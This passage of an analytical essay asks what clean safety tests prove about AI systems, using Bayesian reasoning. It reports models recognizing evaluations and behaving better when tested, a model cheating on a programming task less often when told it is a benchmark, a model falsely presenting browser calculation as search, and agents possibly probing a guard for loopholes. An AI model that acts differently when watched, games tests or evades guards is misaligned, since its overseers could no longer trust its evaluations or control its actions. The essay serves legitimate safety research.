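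OpenAI has tried to make the tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. They counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and predicted how often each would occur after release. Across 60 predictions for three models, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for using a web browser as a calculator while falsely presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Their forecasts for that model were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as its predecessor's, though they were better for rates that changed a good deal.

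These forecasts are still more useful than most statements about AI safety, because events can show them wrong. However, they cover fairly common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10 per cent.

### "Very low" and "low"

AI laboratories mostly describe the risk of catastrophe in words rather than numerical probabilities. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In one section of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from automated research and development to be very low. METR, a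 nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", as Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic explained in a later system card, the safety document released with a new model, that the change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

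A Bayesian would expect a few bad surprises to outweigh many clean tests, so the direction of the change makes sense. We can't assess its size, because neither "low" nor "very low" stands for a probability that one could put into Bayes' rule or later compare with events. The vagueness may be honest, since Ursula, Irene and Jonas can all state exact figures, but these differ by a factor of a hundred because of assumptions that the tests didn't check.

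### Safe, or safe only when tested

So far we have assumed that a system behaves in tests as it would in use. Kira is not sure of this. She starts with Irene's prior but splits the 0.1 in two, giving 0.09 to the hypothesis that the system never fails and 0.01 to the hypothesis that it recognizes every test, behaves well on it, and does X in real use.

After 10,000 clean tests, her probability that the system is safe has risen from 9 per cent to 90 per cent, but her probability that it is safe only when tested, the possibility that worries her most, has also risen, from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Both hypotheses imply a perfect record, so the tests raised their probabilities by the same factor and left the odds between them at nine to one. The tests only counted against the hypothesis that the system has ordinary faults. However long she goes on testing, her credence that the system is safe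 will never pass 90 per cent.

The hypotheses "safe" and "safe only when tested" are non-identifiable from test data, like the denomination of Belot's coin, for Bayesians and learning theorists alike. Two evaluators who give them different odds may come to agree completely about all future tests while disagreeing as much as ever about whether to release the system. In conservative Bayesian inference, an evaluator who commits herself only to a 10 per cent chance that the system is safe must consider a prior that puts the other 90 per cent on "safe only when tested". Then 110 million clean tests no longer raise her worst-case probability of clean use above 10 per cent.

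One could invent a hypothesis of this kind about any product. Kira could reasonably give a probability close to zero to the idea that a bridge carries its load only while inspectors are present. Some cars did behave differently in emissions tests, but only because engineers had designed them to. For AI models, the question is whether they can recognize tests and whether doing so changes their behaviour.

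### Can models tell?

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of three companies' model families. The results depended partly on the choice of transcripts and questions. Which model had written the real transcripts accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and questions that worked well on one model sometimes worked badly on another.

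Other researchers look for the distinction between tests and real use in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the distinction grew clearer with size, following a power law. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on internal activity separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

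Companies' own tests may be easier to spot than these averages suggest. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning showed that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

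Tests can lose their value even if a system sometimes mistakes them for real use, but how often it does so matters. Suppose a system that is safe only when tested mistakes one test in a hundred for real use, and does X in 5 per cent of the cases it takes for real use. In 10,000 tests it would make about 100 such mistakes and do X about five times. A clean record would have a probability of less than 1 per cent, so it would be strong evidence against this hypothesis. If the system did X only once in every 10,000 real uses, the same 100 mistakes would reveal it only about 1 per cent of the time. A clean record therefore provides only as much evidence against such a hypothesis as the tests the system mistook for real use. In one group of about 10,000 transcripts from tests of whether a model schemes against its developers, GPT-5.2 recognized 99.99 per cent as tests, so it missed only about one.

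This comparison overstates the problem in one respect, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not be thinking about whether it is being tested while it works. In the same 10,000 transcripts, GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to being evaluated for alignment 27 per cent of the time, against 0.02 per cent in real conversations. The model may have noticed tests more often than this, because written reasoning can leave out things a model has noticed.

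### Does it change what they do?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's belief about whether it is being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research described some of these in his 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and rarer when they induced that awareness.

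*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports on a programming task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when one added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the "safer when tested" hypothesis predicts a drop that large.

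Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2, a related model, and linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how much to discount the good results.

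It is also not obvious whether models behave more safely in tests or in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' handling of warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction. The models may have misjudged what the testers wanted. This could also explain why a single line that mentioned what the benchmark measured had such an effect on Fable 5.2, though nobody has shown this.

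So a model's test results may be better or worse than its behaviour in use, and Kira needs a third hypothesis, "safer in use than in tests". If the model has a poor record, the odds between this hypothesis and "equally unsafe everywhere" depend on her prior, for the same reason as before.

### Evidence that could change the odds

Evaluators can make progress by collecting data that the hypotheses predict differently, for example by simulating deployment. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. A system that is safe only when it recognizes a test should therefore misbehave in the simulation about as often as in real use. This holds only if the system can't find a difference that GPT-5.2 missed. The simulation also covers only situations that earlier users created, and a model with new abilities will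 meet others.

Researchers can also experiment on a model's internal activity. If they suppress the internal signs of test awareness and the model still behaves well, that contradicts what "safe only when tested" predicts. But if Kira is only 90 per cent sure that the suppression worked, this evidence alone can't lower her 10 per cent credence in that hypothesis much below 1 per cent.

Monitoring the released system is the most direct way to tell the hypotheses apart. Suppose Kira thinks that a system that is safe only when tested would do X about once in 100,000 real uses. A million clean uses would then reduce her credence that the system is safe only when tested from 10 per cent to about five in a million, provided that somebody would have noticed X. But if she thinks that such a system would do X only when it had some rare and valuable opportunity, a million clean uses without that opportunity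 are equally likely under either hypothesis, and her credence stays at 10 per cent.

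## Can a Bayesian AI system be shown safe by theorems of this kind?

Tests could not settle Kira's question, because a clean record is equally consistent with a system that is safe and one that is safe only when tested. Some researchers would therefore check each action just before an AI system takes it, instead of certifying the whole system in advance. Others would make the system itself a cautious Bayesian. Both approaches rely on theorems related to the convergence and merging theorems. The value of such a theorem depends on which environments it covers, whether the true environment must have positive prior probability, whether anyone can do the calculation, and whether the guarantee holds at a definite time.

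### The worst plausible theory

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed a guard program that screens an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The guard has a countable list of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to the guard's observations and to the harm a proposed action might cause. It updates the theories' probabilities by conditionalization and rejects actions that might be too dangerous. Developers need not define harm exactly, but they must supply data that carry information about it, a task the paper leaves to later work.

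Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers proposes to delete some old files, and the guard has three theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the files | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A backup uses some of them | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| A running program needs them | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The average chance of harm, the sum of the products, is about 2.3 per cent. A guard that rejects anything above 5 per cent would allow the deletion, although the real chance of harm is 90 per cent if a running program needs the files. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee on which one unknown member is right and the others can outvote her. Following the most alarmed member would always be safe, but some member can usually imagine a disaster, so the guard considers only theories that are still plausible.

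If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guard can use the theory with the largest product, which here gives a 90 per cent chance of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability one, this figure eventually stays at or above the true chance of harm. This is because the true theory eventually gains and keeps the highest posterior, and from then on another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher chance of harm.

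This guarantee holds whether or not we trust the guard's prior, provided that the true theory is on the list. By the convergence theorem, the prior gives probability zero to the guard failing. Every theory on the list has positive prior probability, so if any of them gave failure a positive chance, the prior would too. The guard therefore succeeds with chance one whichever theory on the list is true. The argument breaks down for uncountable sets of theories, where the prior can give the true theory probability zero, as Greta's did.

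But nobody can tell when the safe period begins. If the true theory has a posterior of 0.3 and gives a 50 per cent chance of harm, and a false theory has a posterior of 0.7 and gives a 30 per cent chance, the false theory has the larger product (0.21 against 0.15) and the guard's figure is too low. The theorem also requires that no two theories on the list give the same probabilities to the observations. Kira's two hypotheses fail this condition if all the observations come from tests.

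### A bound that holds at every moment

A learning agent changes its behaviour, so the data it produces are not independent draws from one distribution. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the bound, described earlier, on how far the posterior of the true theory can ever fall. The guard goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is among those kept at every moment. When it is, the highest probability of harm that the kept theories predict for any action is at least the true probability.

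If the truth has a prior of 1 per cent and the developers want 95 per cent assurance, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The guard would then keep a theory with a posterior of one in 1,500, and that theory alone could block an action. The developers don't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior and have to guess a safe value of α. A simpler bound in the same paper divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the truth. For the old files this gives 0.018/0.0005, or 36, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

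This theorem allows theories that agree on all the observations, which Bengio and colleagues use to discuss tampering. One theory might be about whether harm occurs and another about whether the system records harm. While the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so the odds between them stay the same. With a small enough α, the guard very probably keeps both. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guard can block the first attempt.

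Kira's hypotheses work the same way. Her 10 per cent credence in "safe only when tested" would be far above α, so a guard with her opinions would block any action that would be dangerous if this hypothesis were true. It would keep blocking such actions after any number of clean tests, even if the system were safe. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

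### Ten levers and an explosion

The experiments tested several guards on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. Ten hidden weights, each 0 or 1, determine a lever's average payout, and random noise is added on every pull. If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is roughly the average payout expected from the best lever, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 pulls, and every guard played 10,000 games.

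The guard starts by treating all 1,024 possible sets of weights as equally likely, so α must be below about 0.00005 for 95 per cent assurance. Above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee. When α was close to 0, the guard rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it seldom rejected a lever and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guard that used the average chance of harm, though sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

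Even a guard that used the true weights had many explosions when it allowed any pull with up to a 10 per cent chance of one. Twenty-five pulls at 10 per cent each give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion, so a limit on each action must be far stricter than the risk one will accept overall. More worryingly, a guard with a large α usually underestimated the danger of levers with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, although it overestimated the danger of most levers.

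### When no theory on the list is true

All these bounds assume that the true theory is among those the system considers. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues reply, in line with Berk's result, that even when it is not, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But the bound can then fail. Suppose heads is the harmful outcome and a guard, like Paula, considers only biases of 0.5 and 0.9. If the coin's real bias is 0.7, the guard will end up reporting a 50 per cent chance of harm when the real chance is 70 per cent.

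The posterior may not settle if the theories are equally far from the truth on either side, as in an example from the paper's appendix. Suppose a guard considers only biases of 0.9 and 0.1 towards heads, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.9 by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so the guard will be almost certain of each bias infinitely often. With α at 0.0005, it drops the bias of 0.9 whenever tails are at least four ahead, and then reports a 10 per cent chance of a harmful head.

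Bengio and colleagues hope eventually to replace complete theories of the world with partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, so that the guard would not need one theory that is right about everything. They present this as an open problem.

### An agent that plans for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that is cautious by design. The agent has a countable set of models of its environment and receives a reward after each action. It collects the most probable models until they cover a fixed share β of its posterior, say 95 per cent, and chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so it can also let a mentor decide. It is more likely to do so when the mentor's choices seem likely to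 earn much more reward.

Cohen and Hutter prove a theorem related to Blackwell and Dubins's. If the true environment is in the agent's set of models, then with probability one the distance between the truth and every model the agent is consulting approaches zero, because any other model either merges with the truth or loses all its posterior probability. In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. These results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter point out that no one can guarantee a bounded total loss in every environment, because some environments contain inescapable traps.

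Their safety theorem does hold at every moment. Take any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The agent's set of models contains the true model and a second one that agrees with it until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before the event can change the odds between these two models. This indistinguishability frustrated Kira, but here it protects people, because if β is high enough, the second model is very probably always among those the agent consults. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

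The designers don't have to foresee the catastrophe, as long as a program with limited time and memory could recognize it from the record of actions and observations. But the chance that the agent causes the catastrophe is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior of the twin, so a small prior requires a β very close to 1. If the truth has a prior of 0.01 and its twin is a thousandth as probable, a 95 per cent guarantee requires the agent to consult models that cover 99.99995 per cent of its posterior.

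Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while and the agent could start from the resulting posterior. If this raised the probability of the truth to 1/2, a β of 99.9975 per cent would be enough. The twin would still be a thousandth as probable as the truth, since mentored experience without the event is equally likely under both.

The theorem also applies to good events, so the same pessimism could discourage an unprecedented medical breakthrough. But the agent can do more than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

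To make sure the truth is included, Cohen and Hutter suggest a set of models containing every environment that a program can simulate, at least in a weak sense. As with Solomonoff's mixture, no program can calculate the exact posterior over such a set. They concede that their agent is practical only with very simple sets of models, and they expect better approximate Bayesian methods to help.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

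The largest attempt to build on this work is "Scientist AI", which Bengio and others proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It predicts but has no goals of its own, and it could serve as a guard on agents that do. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a neural network to approximate the Bayesian posterior for statements in ordinary language.

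Most texts in the training data are recorded as "this author wrote X" instead of "X", so the network has to explain why people say things and not just imitate them. The training never rewards the network for what happens in the world after somebody uses its answers. A separate program controls how the network is used and withholds any answer that would, by the network's estimate, raise the probability of harm too much.

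Bengio and colleagues use a prior that covers every causal model a program of any length can describe, with shorter programs more probable. They assume that at least one of these models is exactly right, and support this by the Church–Turing thesis. The resulting posterior can't be calculated, and they assume without proof that enough training brings the network close to it on most of the questions people will ask. If it does, confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become very rare, though a question that people seldom ask could still get one.

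Their main safety theorem, which doesn't rely on this convergence, sorts all possible networks into bands by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous network is then at most C × R at every step. If R were one in a billion and C a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

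The proof is short, but its result depends entirely on R and C, which nobody can calculate in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If one network in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

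They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure is indeed fragile, because a single false belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one network in a hundred had that belief, R would be at least about one in a hundred in some band. They acknowledge in an appendix that the estimate can collapse if harmful errors hardly affect how well a network fits its objective. Finding many dangerous networks in a band would refute a claim that R is small, but no number of failed searches would prove it.

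The theorem also measures danger by the posterior probability of harm, not the true probability. If the posterior misses a hazard because the data don't reveal it, a network that misses the same hazard counts as safe. Small permitted risks can add up too. If each answer may raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.01, a thousand answers could raise them by nearly 10, turning a one-in-a-million chance into about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that this doesn't happen.

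A forecast can also change what it forecasts. If announcing a 90 per cent chance of a bank run would make the chance 90 per cent, and announcing 5 per cent would make it 5 per cent, both forecasts would be accurate. The proposal therefore leaves the choice between them to the separate program, which must use explicit rules, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

Bengio and colleagues address the objection that real posteriors are intractable and real data finite. They reply that approximation errors call for wide safety margins and for withholding uncertain answers, but don't give the network a reason to steer the world. This is a fair answer to the worry about hidden goals, but honest errors can still harm people, and they exclude such errors from the theorem's scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement by the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific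 director, calls the argument a formal case resting on assumptions and not an absolute guarantee. The argument also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, although Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that similar mathematics could produce an agent with such guarantees.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, the "learning-theoretic agenda", aims to base AI safety on a mathematical theory of learning agents. In 2019 she proved a bound on the total loss of an agent that has an expert mentor and a finite set of models. According to Cohen and Hutter, that bound also required the true model to be in the set. The world is far more complicated than any agent inside it, so no model the agent can use is likely to be exactly right. In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish work on "infra-Bayesianism", a theory that weakens this requirement.

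An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result over the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world correctly and leave the rest unspecified. One ornithologist lost confidence in "every even-numbered raven is black" because of misleading observations of odd-numbered ravens. The corresponding infra-Bayesian hypothesis contains every distribution on which the even-numbered ravens are black, whatever the others are like, so no pattern among the odd-numbered ravens can count against it.

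The same change would help the guard whose only hypotheses were biases of 0.5 and 0.9. The hypothesis "the chance of heads is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and may vary from toss to toss" is true of a coin with a bias of 0.7. Its worst case is a 90 per cent chance of a harmful head, which is above the real 70 per cent. The guard would, however, be more cautious. Widening the range to between 0 and 1 would make the hypothesis true of every coin, but the guard would then reject every toss.

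Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies the idea to repeated choices between gambling machines. Suppose one machine has a fixed 0.5 chance of paying a dollar, while the owner of another can reset its chance before every round to anything from 0.4 to 0.7. The first machine gives the best guaranteed average, 50 cents a round. A player who starts without knowing these ranges has to learn them, and Kosoy proves a limit on how far her expected total winnings can fall short of the guaranteed amount, whatever the owner does.

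In one special case, the limit on the shortfall grows like D²√N, where N is the number of rounds and D measures the size of the problem. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, if D is 3, the limit is about 900 dollars after 10,000 rounds, or 9 cents a round, and about 9,000 dollars after a million rounds, or 0.9 cents a round. Kosoy notes that another method is known to achieve D√N in this case.

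The bound holds after any number of rounds, however the owner behaves within the ranges. One of the player's hypotheses must still be true, but it need not be complete. However, the bound limits only an average, and each round starts afresh. The player may lose heavily while she learns, which is acceptable with gambling machines but not with a trap. Kosoy left open when the player's choices can be calculated efficiently and how to extend the results from separate rounds to choices with lasting effects.

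Others have since worked on these questions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) moves from gambling machines to a broader class of decisions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) concerns how much computation is needed, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with ordinary ones.

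### What each guarantee asks for

| Theorem | Covers | Must the truth be in the prior? | Can anyone calculate it? | Holds at a definite time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, independent data | every theory on the list, with chance one | yes | only approximately, except in small problems | no, only from some unknown time on |
| Guard, dependent data | every theory on the list, with a chance of at least 1 − δ | yes | harder still, since the guard must find all the plausible theories | yes, at every moment |
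| Pessimistic agent, no unprecedented events | every environment in the set, with a chance that depends on β | yes | only for very simple sets | yes, at every moment |
| Scientist AI, few dangerous networks | danger as the posterior judges it | not for the theorem, but the posterior may otherwise miss real hazards | the network approximates the posterior, and nobody can calculate R or C | yes, at every training step |
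| Imprecise gambling machines | everything that a true hypothesis allows, on average | a true but incomplete hypothesis is enough | efficient methods were left open | yes, after any number of rounds |

Glymour's and Earman's complaint, that the Bayesian is merely certain of her own success, doesn't apply to the two guards or the pessimistic agent, because their guarantees are about chances in the true environment, whichever member of the set that is. The set serves the same purpose as a learning theorist's background assumptions. The assumption that the set contains the truth is very strong, since a complete theory of the world has to predict everything the system will ever observe.

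### Guarding the guard

In practice, the guard would be a neural network that approximates the calculation, and none of the bounds on harm covers the network's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues raise this as an open problem and ask how to make sure the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the guard.

A small error rate gives little assurance of safety if the agent can search for the guard's errors. Suppose the guard wrongly approves one dangerous action in a million. An agent that tried a million dangerous actions at random would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past the guard, and an agent that had learned where the errors lie would need far fewer tries. Developers would need about three million tests without an error to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below one in a million. Someone would also have to know independently that the action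 in each test was dangerous.
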